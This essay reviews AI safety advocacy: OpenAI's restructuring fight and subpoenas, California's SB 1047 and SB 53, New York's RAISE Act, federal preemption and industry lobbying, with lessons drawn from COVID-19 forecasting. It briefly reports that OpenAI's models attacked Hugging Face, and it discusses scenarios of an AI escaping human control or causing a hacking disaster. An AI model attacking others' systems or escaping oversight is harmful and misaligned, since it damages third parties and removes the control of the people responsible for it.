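The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring came closest to changing a major company decision. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later created and controlled a for-profit company. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control.

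Opponents appealed mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states and could have sued to stop the plan. More than 50 California organizations, led in part by the San Francisco Foundation, asked their attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published a letter asking both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge.

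On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. The restructuring went through in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and received a stake of about 26%. Many of the critics were still unhappy, partly because the new structure removed the old limit on investors' profits.

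The evidence for this campaign's influence is stronger than for any other campaign here. OpenAI had one plan before the campaign's main push and a different one afterward, and its statement gave outside pressure some of the credit. But the term "civic leaders" is vague and could include people who advised OpenAI privately and never signed anything. The attorneys general had a duty to examine the plan whether or not anyone wrote to them. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI to stop the plan, and in February 2025 he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to argue that control was worth little.

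The coalition probably helped by giving the attorneys general legal arguments and showing them that people cared about the outcome. Its influence can't be separated from that of the attorneys general, but unlike the signatories of the pause letter, it had found officials who could say no to OpenAI.

The Midas Project joined later. It published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history, in June 2025. It then organized an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures asking OpenAI to be transparent about the change. Both came after the May decision, so they can't have caused it, but they may have added to the pressure over the final terms.

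### The subpoenas

OpenAI responded to some of these critics with subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents. It began sending them in August 2025 as part of its legal dispute with Musk. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received two in early August, one for Encode and one for himself. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. On the evening of August 19, a man brought another to Johnston's home, this one for The Midas Project.

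OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that six had no part in the lawsuit. The exception was Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information on donors and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid. Johnston said OpenAI also asked which former employees and congressional offices his group had spoken to, and what it had told the former employees.

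Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company issued the subpoenas to find out whether critics had coordinated with Musk and who was funding them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that delivery by a sheriff is standard and that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. Calvin saw the subpoenas as intimidation over SB 53, a California AI bill that Encode supported. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only commented on making it consistent with other standards.

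The groups denied any link to Musk. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin answered that the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. Johnston said The Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He said it had once written that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Some OpenAI employees also publicly questioned the subpoenas.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI asked for. Musk was both a competitor and an opponent in court, and if he had secretly paid for a campaign against the restructuring, that could have been relevant to the case. But it poorly explains why OpenAI wanted a tiny nonprofit's conversations with Congress. OpenAI could have asked each group whether it had taken Musk's money, a question Johnston said he would gladly have answered.

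The subpoenas burdened small groups far more than they burdened OpenAI, whatever OpenAI intended. Johnston says in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after reading the news coverage. An organization with one employee can't easily answer lawyers and campaign at the same time.

The subpoenas show that OpenAI had noticed these groups, but not that it changed a product, a policy or the restructuring because of them. OpenAI's lawyers were looking for evidence against Musk, and they might have subpoenaed even critics the company thought harmless.

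### Permission and restraint

The scientists who would run the trial supported 1Day Sooner, while AI groups that ask for limits meet resistance from the companies they want to restrain. AI Impacts lists the slow approval of challenge trials as an example of society holding back a useful technology for ethical reasons. 1Day Sooner opposed this kind of caution, whereas PauseAI wants more of it in AI.

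Campaigners for farm animals have a rule of thumb that a company gives in when it expects to lose more by fighting the campaign than by doing what the campaigners ask. A restaurant chain that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient, and animal welfare groups have won thousands of cage-free pledges. An AI developer that stops training for six months might lose its position in the market, and 100 protesters cannot threaten it with a comparable loss.

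The AI campaigns fit this rule fairly well. Google eventually named the outside testers of a model, which required almost no sacrifice. Finishing a safety framework took xAI some staff time. Leaving the nonprofit in control was a much bigger concession for OpenAI, but the attorneys general could have made refusing even worse for the company. Nobody could impose such consequences on the companies that ignored the pause letter.

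AI groups also have a harder time saying whom they represent. 1Day Sooner had a list of people who had agreed to take a particular risk. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, nearly everyone is at risk, so no group can claim to speak for the people affected as 1Day Sooner could for those on its list. PauseAI's members wrote to Parliament as ordinary constituents. The groups in California had a somewhat stronger claim, because OpenAI's nonprofit held its assets for the public's benefit and the law made an official responsible for protecting those assets.

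Consent also works differently in the two cases. 1Day Sooner argued that informed adults should be allowed to accept risk for the good of others. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, argued nearly the reverse when he signed PauseAI's letter. He told TIME that companies should not involve the public in experiments, and compared Google to a carmaker that asks people for feedback when the brakes fail. Fraser-Urquhart had volunteered, and doctors monitored him in quarantine. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had no safety report to read, so they could not give the same informed consent.

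## Have advocacy groups changed AI law?

1Day Sooner needed officials to permit one kind of trial. AI groups that want to bind companies usually need a new law, which takes a legislator to introduce it, a majority to pass it and, in American states, a governor to sign it. Their clearest results are in California, where three small groups helped write an ambitious AI safety bill in 2024. The governor vetoed it, then signed a much weaker one a year later.

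### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He had become interested in the subject at gatherings in the city where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI. In California, an outside group can be a bill's official sponsor, which usually means that it helps to write the bill and find votes for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists three sponsors:

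- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction
- Encode Justice (now Encode), a youth group that a teenager had founded
- Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted more people to share in the benefits of AI.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 agree that these groups did much of the work on the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters, many of the bill's details came from its sponsors, including the economic group's plan for a public computing cluster. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, claims that the Center for AI Safety drafted the bill "in all but name". Both sides had reasons to exaggerate the groups' role, since supporters wanted credit and opponents wanted to present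 the bill as the work of outsiders. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the center before he joined Encode, said the center had set up its lobbying arm after Wiener and other policymakers asked for help. Wiener wanted a bill and needed technical advice, which the center could give him.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked whether the developer complied.

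OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several prominent investors and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. Wiener made concessions in August. Fortune (2024) reports that he dropped a proposed state regulator from the bill, and that Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms. The version that reached Newsom still included a smaller supervisory board.

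Meanwhile, the sponsors looked for allies outside AI safety. Encode recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, which also includes more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, and several other unions. Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9.

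Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored how people used a model. Astral Codex Ten's sources did not believe him, because the bill's opponents had mostly complained that it might regulate too much. They suspected Newsom was repaying wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. That is possible, but the account comes from the losing side and doesn't show that a donor changed Newsom's mind.

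### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group called for more transparency, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which he then expanded to follow the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, along with the Secure AI Project, another small advocacy group. In July, Encode AI (2025) presented the new version as a way to put the experts' recommendations into law. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

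| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unsafe models | Ban on release | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
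| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | New state board | Existing agencies |

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and risks. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of its catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models that only their own staff use. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

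SB 53 sets no standard that a framework has to meet, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. Its penalties are also much smaller than those in SB 1047. If a model cost $500 million in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first offense that caused serious harm is $1 million under SB 53, while it would have been $50 million under SB 1047.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further in its last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside evaluator who discovers a danger lacks the protection an employee would have.

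### How much credit the sponsors can claim

California would probably not have passed SB 53 in 2025 without the small groups. They helped write SB 1047, Newsom's veto of that bill led him to commission the report, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. The legislature's documents name the sponsors of both bills, which is better evidence than most advocacy groups have of their influence.

The advocacy groups still have to share the credit. Wiener chose to try again after the veto, and Newsom had written in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI had also caused a scandal in May 2024 by pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Tran (2025) argues in *Governing Frontier AI* that the scandal helped build support for whistleblower protections.

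The sponsors' effect on the law's content is harder to see. Much of the text follows the experts' report, and Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, including publishing a safety framework, an idea METR had helped to start. The law therefore requires little new from most large developers, although it makes it harder for them to drop these practices. It matters more for companies such as xAI, which critics had accused of hiding its safety tests.

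Industry's influence on the final text is better documented than the sponsors', because the committee named specific changes that it said answered opponents' concerns. Some opponents of SB 1047 came to like SB 53, which partly reflects how much the sponsors gave up. Tran mentions Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House. After the veto, Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency or whistleblower protection, and SB 53 came close to doing that.

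A long list of supporters proves little by itself. The committee's list of 56 supporters of SB 53 includes Encode three times, under slightly different names. But it also includes major unions and the University of California, which a state legislator can't easily dismiss as fringe.

### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, a legislator did more of the work himself. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the state assembly, has a master's degree in machine learning and worked in the technology industry. Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) reports that he wrote a first draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers. He revised it that December and asked for comments again. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quotes him as saying that some companies gave substantial comments, while certain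 venture capital groups declined to comment and later spent money to kill the bill.

Bores told Transformer that he acted because companies had broken the spirit of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. Advocacy groups supported him, but there is less evidence than in California that they shaped the bill. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president for public policy, spoke in favor of the bill when the legislature passed it in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The AI Alliance, an industry group, replied that developers can't foresee every harm and might stop offering advanced models in New York.

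The legislature's vote settled less than it would in many other states. New York's governor can ask for amendments to a bill that has already passed, and legislators often agree to avoid a veto. In December the governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing almost the entire RAISE Act with the text of SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what happened next:

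| | Passed by the legislature | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for deciding which developers to cover | Cost of computing | Revenue | Revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents to report | Actual incidents and imminent threats | Confirmed incidents only | Confirmed incidents and those a developer reasonably suspects |
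| Unsafe models | Ban on release | No ban | No ban |

Legislators also won a new state office to oversee AI and a requirement to describe safety measures in detail. Hochul signed the act on December 19, before the agreed revisions were added to the text, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The change from computing costs to revenue could exempt some powerful developers. A startup that has raised billions of dollars can train a frontier model before it sells anything. The original bill would have covered such a company once it spent more than $100 million on computing for training, but the final version covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

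Against its sponsors' wishes, SB 53 gave Hochul a weaker text that another Democratic governor had already signed, and made it easy to argue that the two states should have the same rules. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final act for that reason. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to the conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

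On December 12, during the bargaining and a week before the signing, more than 150 New York parents sent Hochul a letter that The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether had organized. The letter may have strengthened the legislators' position, but Bores and his co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, already had good reason to fight for the 72-hour deadline because it was in their own bill.

### The federal ban on state laws

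In 2025, Republican leaders wanted Congress to pass a measure that would have put both state laws in danger. In May, the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the ban in the Senate and linked it to federal money for broadband.

The AI policy groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the ban, but its other opponents were far more powerful than any AI safety group. They included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators, 17 Republican governors, unions and child-safety groups.

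The key figure was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, where the music industry had won a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. On June 29, she agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. The next day she withdrew her support, saying the compromise did not protect the people who most needed protection. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and even Cruz voted with the majority.

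The question was less settled than the margin suggests. A compromise had nearly succeeded two days earlier, and once it collapsed, senators had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. To show that they changed the result, the AI groups would need evidence that they influenced Blackburn or the governors. Her public reasons concerned children, artists and conservatives, and the governors defended their states' rights. The AI groups supplied information and helped coordinate the opposition, but the ban would probably have failed without them.

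The victory was also incomplete. Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill that fall. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists among the year's main policy events. He directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but the order could not repeal them.

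### Federal bills in 2026

Members of Congress now want to offer federal requirements in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The draft is stricter on this point than California's SB 53, which does not require outside audits.

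Unions and consumer advocates attacked the proposed freeze on state AI laws, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's latest data suggest, they would double ten times during the three-year freeze, a roughly thousandfold increase.

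Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Advocacy groups therefore have to decide whether a power that California refused to create is worth giving up the state laws they have already won. The trade would be good if Congress passed a strong law and officials enforced it, but if the law were weak or unenforced, states could no longer fill the gap.

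These are two of dozens of proposals in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Whatever passes, advocacy groups will find it hard to prove that they caused it, because other events could also explain it. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face two months before the Senate draft appeared, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election result to improve the chances of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

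### The lawsuit against developers

Some nonprofits have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other organizations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs want to stop further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

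A small group can force a company to respond by suing it, whereas the company can ignore an open letter. The companies' past warnings could also hurt them in court by making it harder to argue that nobody takes the danger seriously.

The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it diverted staff time or other resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. They then have to persuade a judge to halt an entire line of research because of harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. The outcome is uncertain, and the suit has not changed any developer's plans so far.

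### Members of Parliament in Britain

British campaigners have gathered many parliamentarians' signatures but have not won a law. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, began briefing members of Parliament individually in late 2024 and asked them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed such rules, including former defense secretary Des Browne. PauseAI's British branch gathered 60 parliamentarians' signatures for its 2025 letter to Google, but the letter did not ask for legislation.

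Before either campaign began, the Labour Party had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new Labour government repeated the promise in vaguer terms that July but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. If it does introduce one, the manifesto promise will be at least as good an explanation as ControlAI's briefings, unless statements by ministers or early drafts show that the campaign changed the bill's contents or timing.

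The signatures are still evidence that lawmakers will endorse a strong position on AI when someone explains it to them in person. But a British government controls most of Parliament's timetable, and many of the signatories sit in the unelected House of Lords. A hundred sympathetic parliamentarians may achieve less than one determined state senator, because they can ask questions and propose amendments but can't put a government bill on the agenda as Wiener put SB 1047 before California's Senate.

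### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy tried to do in Washington what the three sponsors did in Sacramento, but with more ambitious aims. It wrote a model law that would require licenses for developers of the most powerful AI, have independent auditors test their models, and give officials emergency powers. Congress was unlikely to pass this soon, so the group also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for advanced AI.

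Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, or about four a week. They also organized eight briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers, and an event where researchers demonstrated dangerous uses of AI. A former employee later said "we don't really know" whether this had worked.

The best evidence is that congressional offices accepted the group's edits to three draft bills. One edit expanded the powers of a safety office, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. This counts as adoption in the terms used for the other groups, although the edits have no legal effect unless the bills pass. The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three offices quoted it in press releases.

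The group closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The former employee first blamed funders, saying that they demanded too much of advocacy groups and preferred research. Several people who knew the funders disagreed and said the group's own mistakes had mattered more. It had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Its leaders also disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee later gave these failings more weight but still thought the funders' standards were too high.

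### Research or advocacy?

The closure became part of a larger argument about what donors should fund. The group's former executive director estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. His colleague put it closer to five to one and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of all AI safety funding. Both were trying to raise money for advocacy, and their estimates depend on who counts as an advocate.

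They argue that AI developers have bad incentives, which more research won't change. A company gains most of the profit from releasing a model early, while the public bears much of the risk. Researchers have already proposed many remedies, such as audits and whistleblower protection, but somebody has to explain them to lawmakers. The former director estimated that an average congressional staffer can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI.

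Donors have reasons to hesitate to fund advocacy, because bad advocacy can produce a harmful law or turn AI safety into a partisan cause, while a bad research project mostly wastes money. Some participants in the debate think AI safety already became partisan when advocates worked with the Biden administration on its executive order, which Trump then revoked. A clumsy group might also use up staffers' limited time for the subject. The former employee doubted this, pointing out that a congressman who attended the group's demonstration later went to other AI safety events.

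Technical research has another advantage. If researchers find a cheap way to make models safer, developers may adopt it voluntarily, and advocates would not have to overcome a rich industry's opposition in Congress.

Tax law also explains part of the imbalance. Gifts to American groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't easily fund these groups. So even if every funder wanted to pay for lobbying, some of the money that goes to research would not be available for it.

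California's experience suggests that advocacy and research depend on each other. The sponsors' campaign brought the issue to Newsom, but he signed a bill only after academics wrote a report he could rely on. The sponsors had also found a senator who wanted to legislate. The Center for AI Policy had far less chance of passing a licensing law because few members of Congress were ready to propose one. Extra money for advocacy would probably achieve the most where a legislator already wants a bill but lacks the expertise to write it.

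### What industry spends

AI companies and their investors can spend far more than advocacy groups. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects, not just AI. OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Encode, which helped sponsor both California bills, had three full-time staff in 2025.

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer. Its contracts with lobbying firms were worth more than $250,000, and one included plans to recruit local people and organize petitions. It also paid almost $60,000 for Google ads against the RAISE Act, and Google showed them more than 6 million times. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) puts technology companies' total spending on lobbying against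 the act in the millions of dollars, but that figure comes from the bill's sponsor.

The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Tech Brew (2025) reports that it had $100 million from venture capital firms and AI companies, and that its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. The Tech Oversight Project compares its approach to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which paid for attack advertisements on subjects unrelated to cryptocurrency. Such spending can deter other legislators from pursuing AI bills even if the targeted candidate wins.

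Companies also get more chances to speak to Congress. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry was the largest group, with 37% of the witnesses, or about 38 people, while academics made up 15%.

Despite its money, the industry has not gotten everything it wanted. The federal ban failed, and both governors signed laws that many companies had opposed. But the industry avoided the provisions that would have constrained developers most. Neither law bans unsafe releases, and legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 before passing it.

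The two sides are also no longer simply companies against small nonprofits. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes candidates whom Leading the Future backs. Although small for Anthropic, the donation is very large for an advocacy group. It helps the campaign for regulation compete, but it also gives opponents a reason to say that the campaign serves one developer's interests.

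## Where does the comparison with the pandemic fail?

Unlike 1Day Sooner, AI advocacy groups face an industry that spends millions of dollars to stop them. Their situation differs from that of the pandemic groups in other ways too, and some of the best evidence on this comes from people who worked in both fields.

### From AI alignment to epidemic forecasting

Before the pandemic, Jan Kulveit worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2020 he left that work for a year, partly because, according to Kulveit and Leech's *Experimental longtermism* (2022), AI safety researchers rarely find out whether they are right. The catastrophe they want to prevent may be years away or may never come. They also had theories about how governments behave in a crisis, which the pandemic would test within months.

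Kulveit expected epidemic modelers to concentrate on prestigious clients in rich countries, keep their raw results private, and produce forecasts that officials couldn't use. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act, then founded a group called EpidemicForecasting. Kulveit's *What we tried* (2022) describes its method. Skilled forecasters estimated numbers that nobody could observe directly, such as the true number of infections in a few countries. The team used simple models to extend these estimates to other countries and fed the results into a large epidemic model. Its website then showed what might happen in each country with no restrictions, a mild response or a strong one. The infection estimates often differed from the confirmed case counts by a factor of ten to a hundred.

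More governments asked for help than the team could handle. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modeling group run by the Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency. It turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people.

The team also helped a large vaccine manufacturer forecast where the virus would be spreading months later, so that the company could put its trials there. A trial with 30,000 participants that needs 150 infections takes five weeks if 0.1% of participants catch the virus each week, but 25 weeks if only 0.02% do. In the end the virus was so widespread that the choice of site mattered little and challenge trials were less useful.

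The team's best-known work was a paper in the journal *Science* on which government restrictions had slowed the virus. An influential report from Imperial College London had estimated only the combined effect of the restrictions, because its data couldn't separate the individual effects. If every country closes its schools and bans large gatherings on the same day, nobody can tell which measure worked. Kulveit's colleagues used data from countries that had introduced restrictions in different combinations and at different times. *Science* accepted the paper about half a year after they began, and it became one of the ten most discussed in the journal's history by one measure of online attention. Civil servants in several governments used it.

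Kulveit's list of contributors includes Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Epoch AI. So at least one person worked in both the pandemic groups and the AI trackers, though this doesn't show that Epoch AI took its methods from EpidemicForecasting.

In his own country, the Czech Republic, Kulveit helped design a contact-tracing system in March 2020. He later sat on a small committee that designed a system for adjusting restrictions automatically as the measured risk changed. From March to June 2021, he helped run a scientific group that guided the government's response.

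Helping write a country's rules is stronger evidence of influence than being cited, but Kulveit is the main source for this account, and confidentiality agreements prevent him from giving details. It is also hard to tell whether an adviser did any good, even when deaths can be counted. When a reader pointed out that Czechia had ended up with one of the world's highest death rates, Kulveit replied that the country had changed its health minister four times and that some ministers had little interest in outside advice. He added that differences in how countries report deaths distort the ranking.

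The team also lost an opportunity in June 2020. *How we failed* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) estimates that $100,000 to $500,000 would have paid for a public forecast giving Western countries about three months' warning of new waves. One funder offered $100,000, but Oxford couldn't accept it in a way that let the team hire forecasters in time. The funder couldn't give the money to a charity it hadn't vetted, and vetting would have cost too much for such a small grant. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, did not fund the forecast. Kulveit and Leech acknowledge their conflict of interest. Nobody can know how accurate the forecast would have been or whether any government would have acted on it.

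### Being right and being heard

Kulveit and Leech concluded that access to officials mattered more than being right. They belonged to a loose community around effective altruism and the online forum LessWrong. Many of its members favored masks well before the CDC recommended them on April 3, 2020, and some were only a few contacts away from the agency. Open Philanthropy, for example, was a major funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which presumably had contacts at the CDC. Yet the community had little effect on American policy.

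According to *How we failed*, it had more influence in Britain, through one reader of LessWrong, the prime minister's chief adviser Dominic Cummings. In Czechia, Kulveit could speak to members of the government himself. Kulveit and Leech's *Different forms of capital* (2022) argues that knowing someone who knows an official may be good enough in normal times, but in a catastrophe it is far better to know the minister.

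These few cases, told by people who took part in them, are weak evidence for a general rule. One reader objected that the authors offered little proof that the community was right early. A campaign for homemade masks also had a large effect, although it didn't start in a minister's office. Czechs took up masks within a week or two. The speaker Petr Ludwig then promoted the idea abroad, and Kulveit and Leech think he brought it to Western countries weeks sooner. Still, their conclusion fits what happened with AI in California, where small groups got furthest once they had a state senator who wanted to legislate.

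### When the lessons carry over

Kulveit and Leech's *Hinges and crises* (2022) gives four conditions under which lessons from COVID-19 could apply to another large risk:

- The crisis unfolds over weeks or years, not seconds or hours.
- Governments have some role.
- People can see at least part of the risk.
- The general public is engaged in some way.

All four conditions roughly hold for AI in 2026. Models have improved over months and years, and governments have begun to regulate them. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in public view, and campaigners have sued developers and lobbied lawmakers. The conditions would no longer hold if a single system suddenly became far more capable and escaped human control within hours. Kulveit and Leech explicitly exclude this case.

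One reader thought that case was the likely one. In his scenario, a laboratory trains a powerful system, nothing looks unusual from outside, and the public learns of the danger only when it is too late to act. Kulveit thought this less likely and listed several slower possibilities. In one, an AI system built for hacking causes a major disaster and the world reacts. The Hugging Face attack was much smaller, but it led to a Senate inquiry and new pledges from developers.

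Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that COVID-19 showed gradual progress in AI might not be much safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved. Many people hoped it would be safer because societies could learn from smaller failures, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna pointed out that the pandemic had offered all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. They had not learned enough from SARS, a related virus that spread in 2003. Many countries did little in February 2020, when they could have bought protective equipment and prepared to test people, and articles comparing the virus to flu were still appearing in March.

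Rohin Shah, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued that most institutions had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for AI if the important decisions took years. He added that developers can fix a dangerous model before they release it, while nobody can stop every new virus from appearing. He also argued at first that the pandemic had brought many new problems, but when another reader pointed out that governments had mishandled familiar ones too, he conceded that this didn't excuse the failures.

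Another reader thought that the virus, which was unknown until shortly before it disrupted the world, was more like a sudden leap in AI. The reader expected AI to do a great deal of valuable work long before it became dangerous, so people would notice it, just as they notice cars. Krakovna replied that people can notice a technology without worrying about it. If every home had a robot, some people would take the danger more seriously, while others would say that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

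Later events support both sides. AI became obvious to everyone years before any catastrophe, as that reader expected. But Anthropic's models may have crossed an early-warning threshold in July 2026, and METR didn't say so publicly until 16 weeks later. Shah's two months might be enough for officials to decide on a response, but only once they have a clear warning.

Governments may also lose interest after reacting. A reply to *Hinges and crises* quotes Sammy Martin's June 2020 thesis that governments and individuals react to danger more strongly than many people suspected, but can't sustain the effort without an imminent threat. If Martin is right, AI groups can expect their best opportunities in the weeks after a serious incident, but some of what they win then is likely to lapse.

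### Who holds the data

Both fields depend on data that someone else controls. But states published their COVID-19 figures, while developers keep many of theirs secret.

The difference also makes outsiders' estimates about AI harder to check later. EpidemicForecasting's reviewers objected to its use of forecasters' judgments as inputs, and a reader of *How we failed* asked how the team knew the judgments were accurate. The team answered that antibody surveys, which test a sample of the population for past infection, had since shown that some of its methods came much closer to reality than many published papers. No equivalent survey exists for checking estimates of a secretive developer's training compute.

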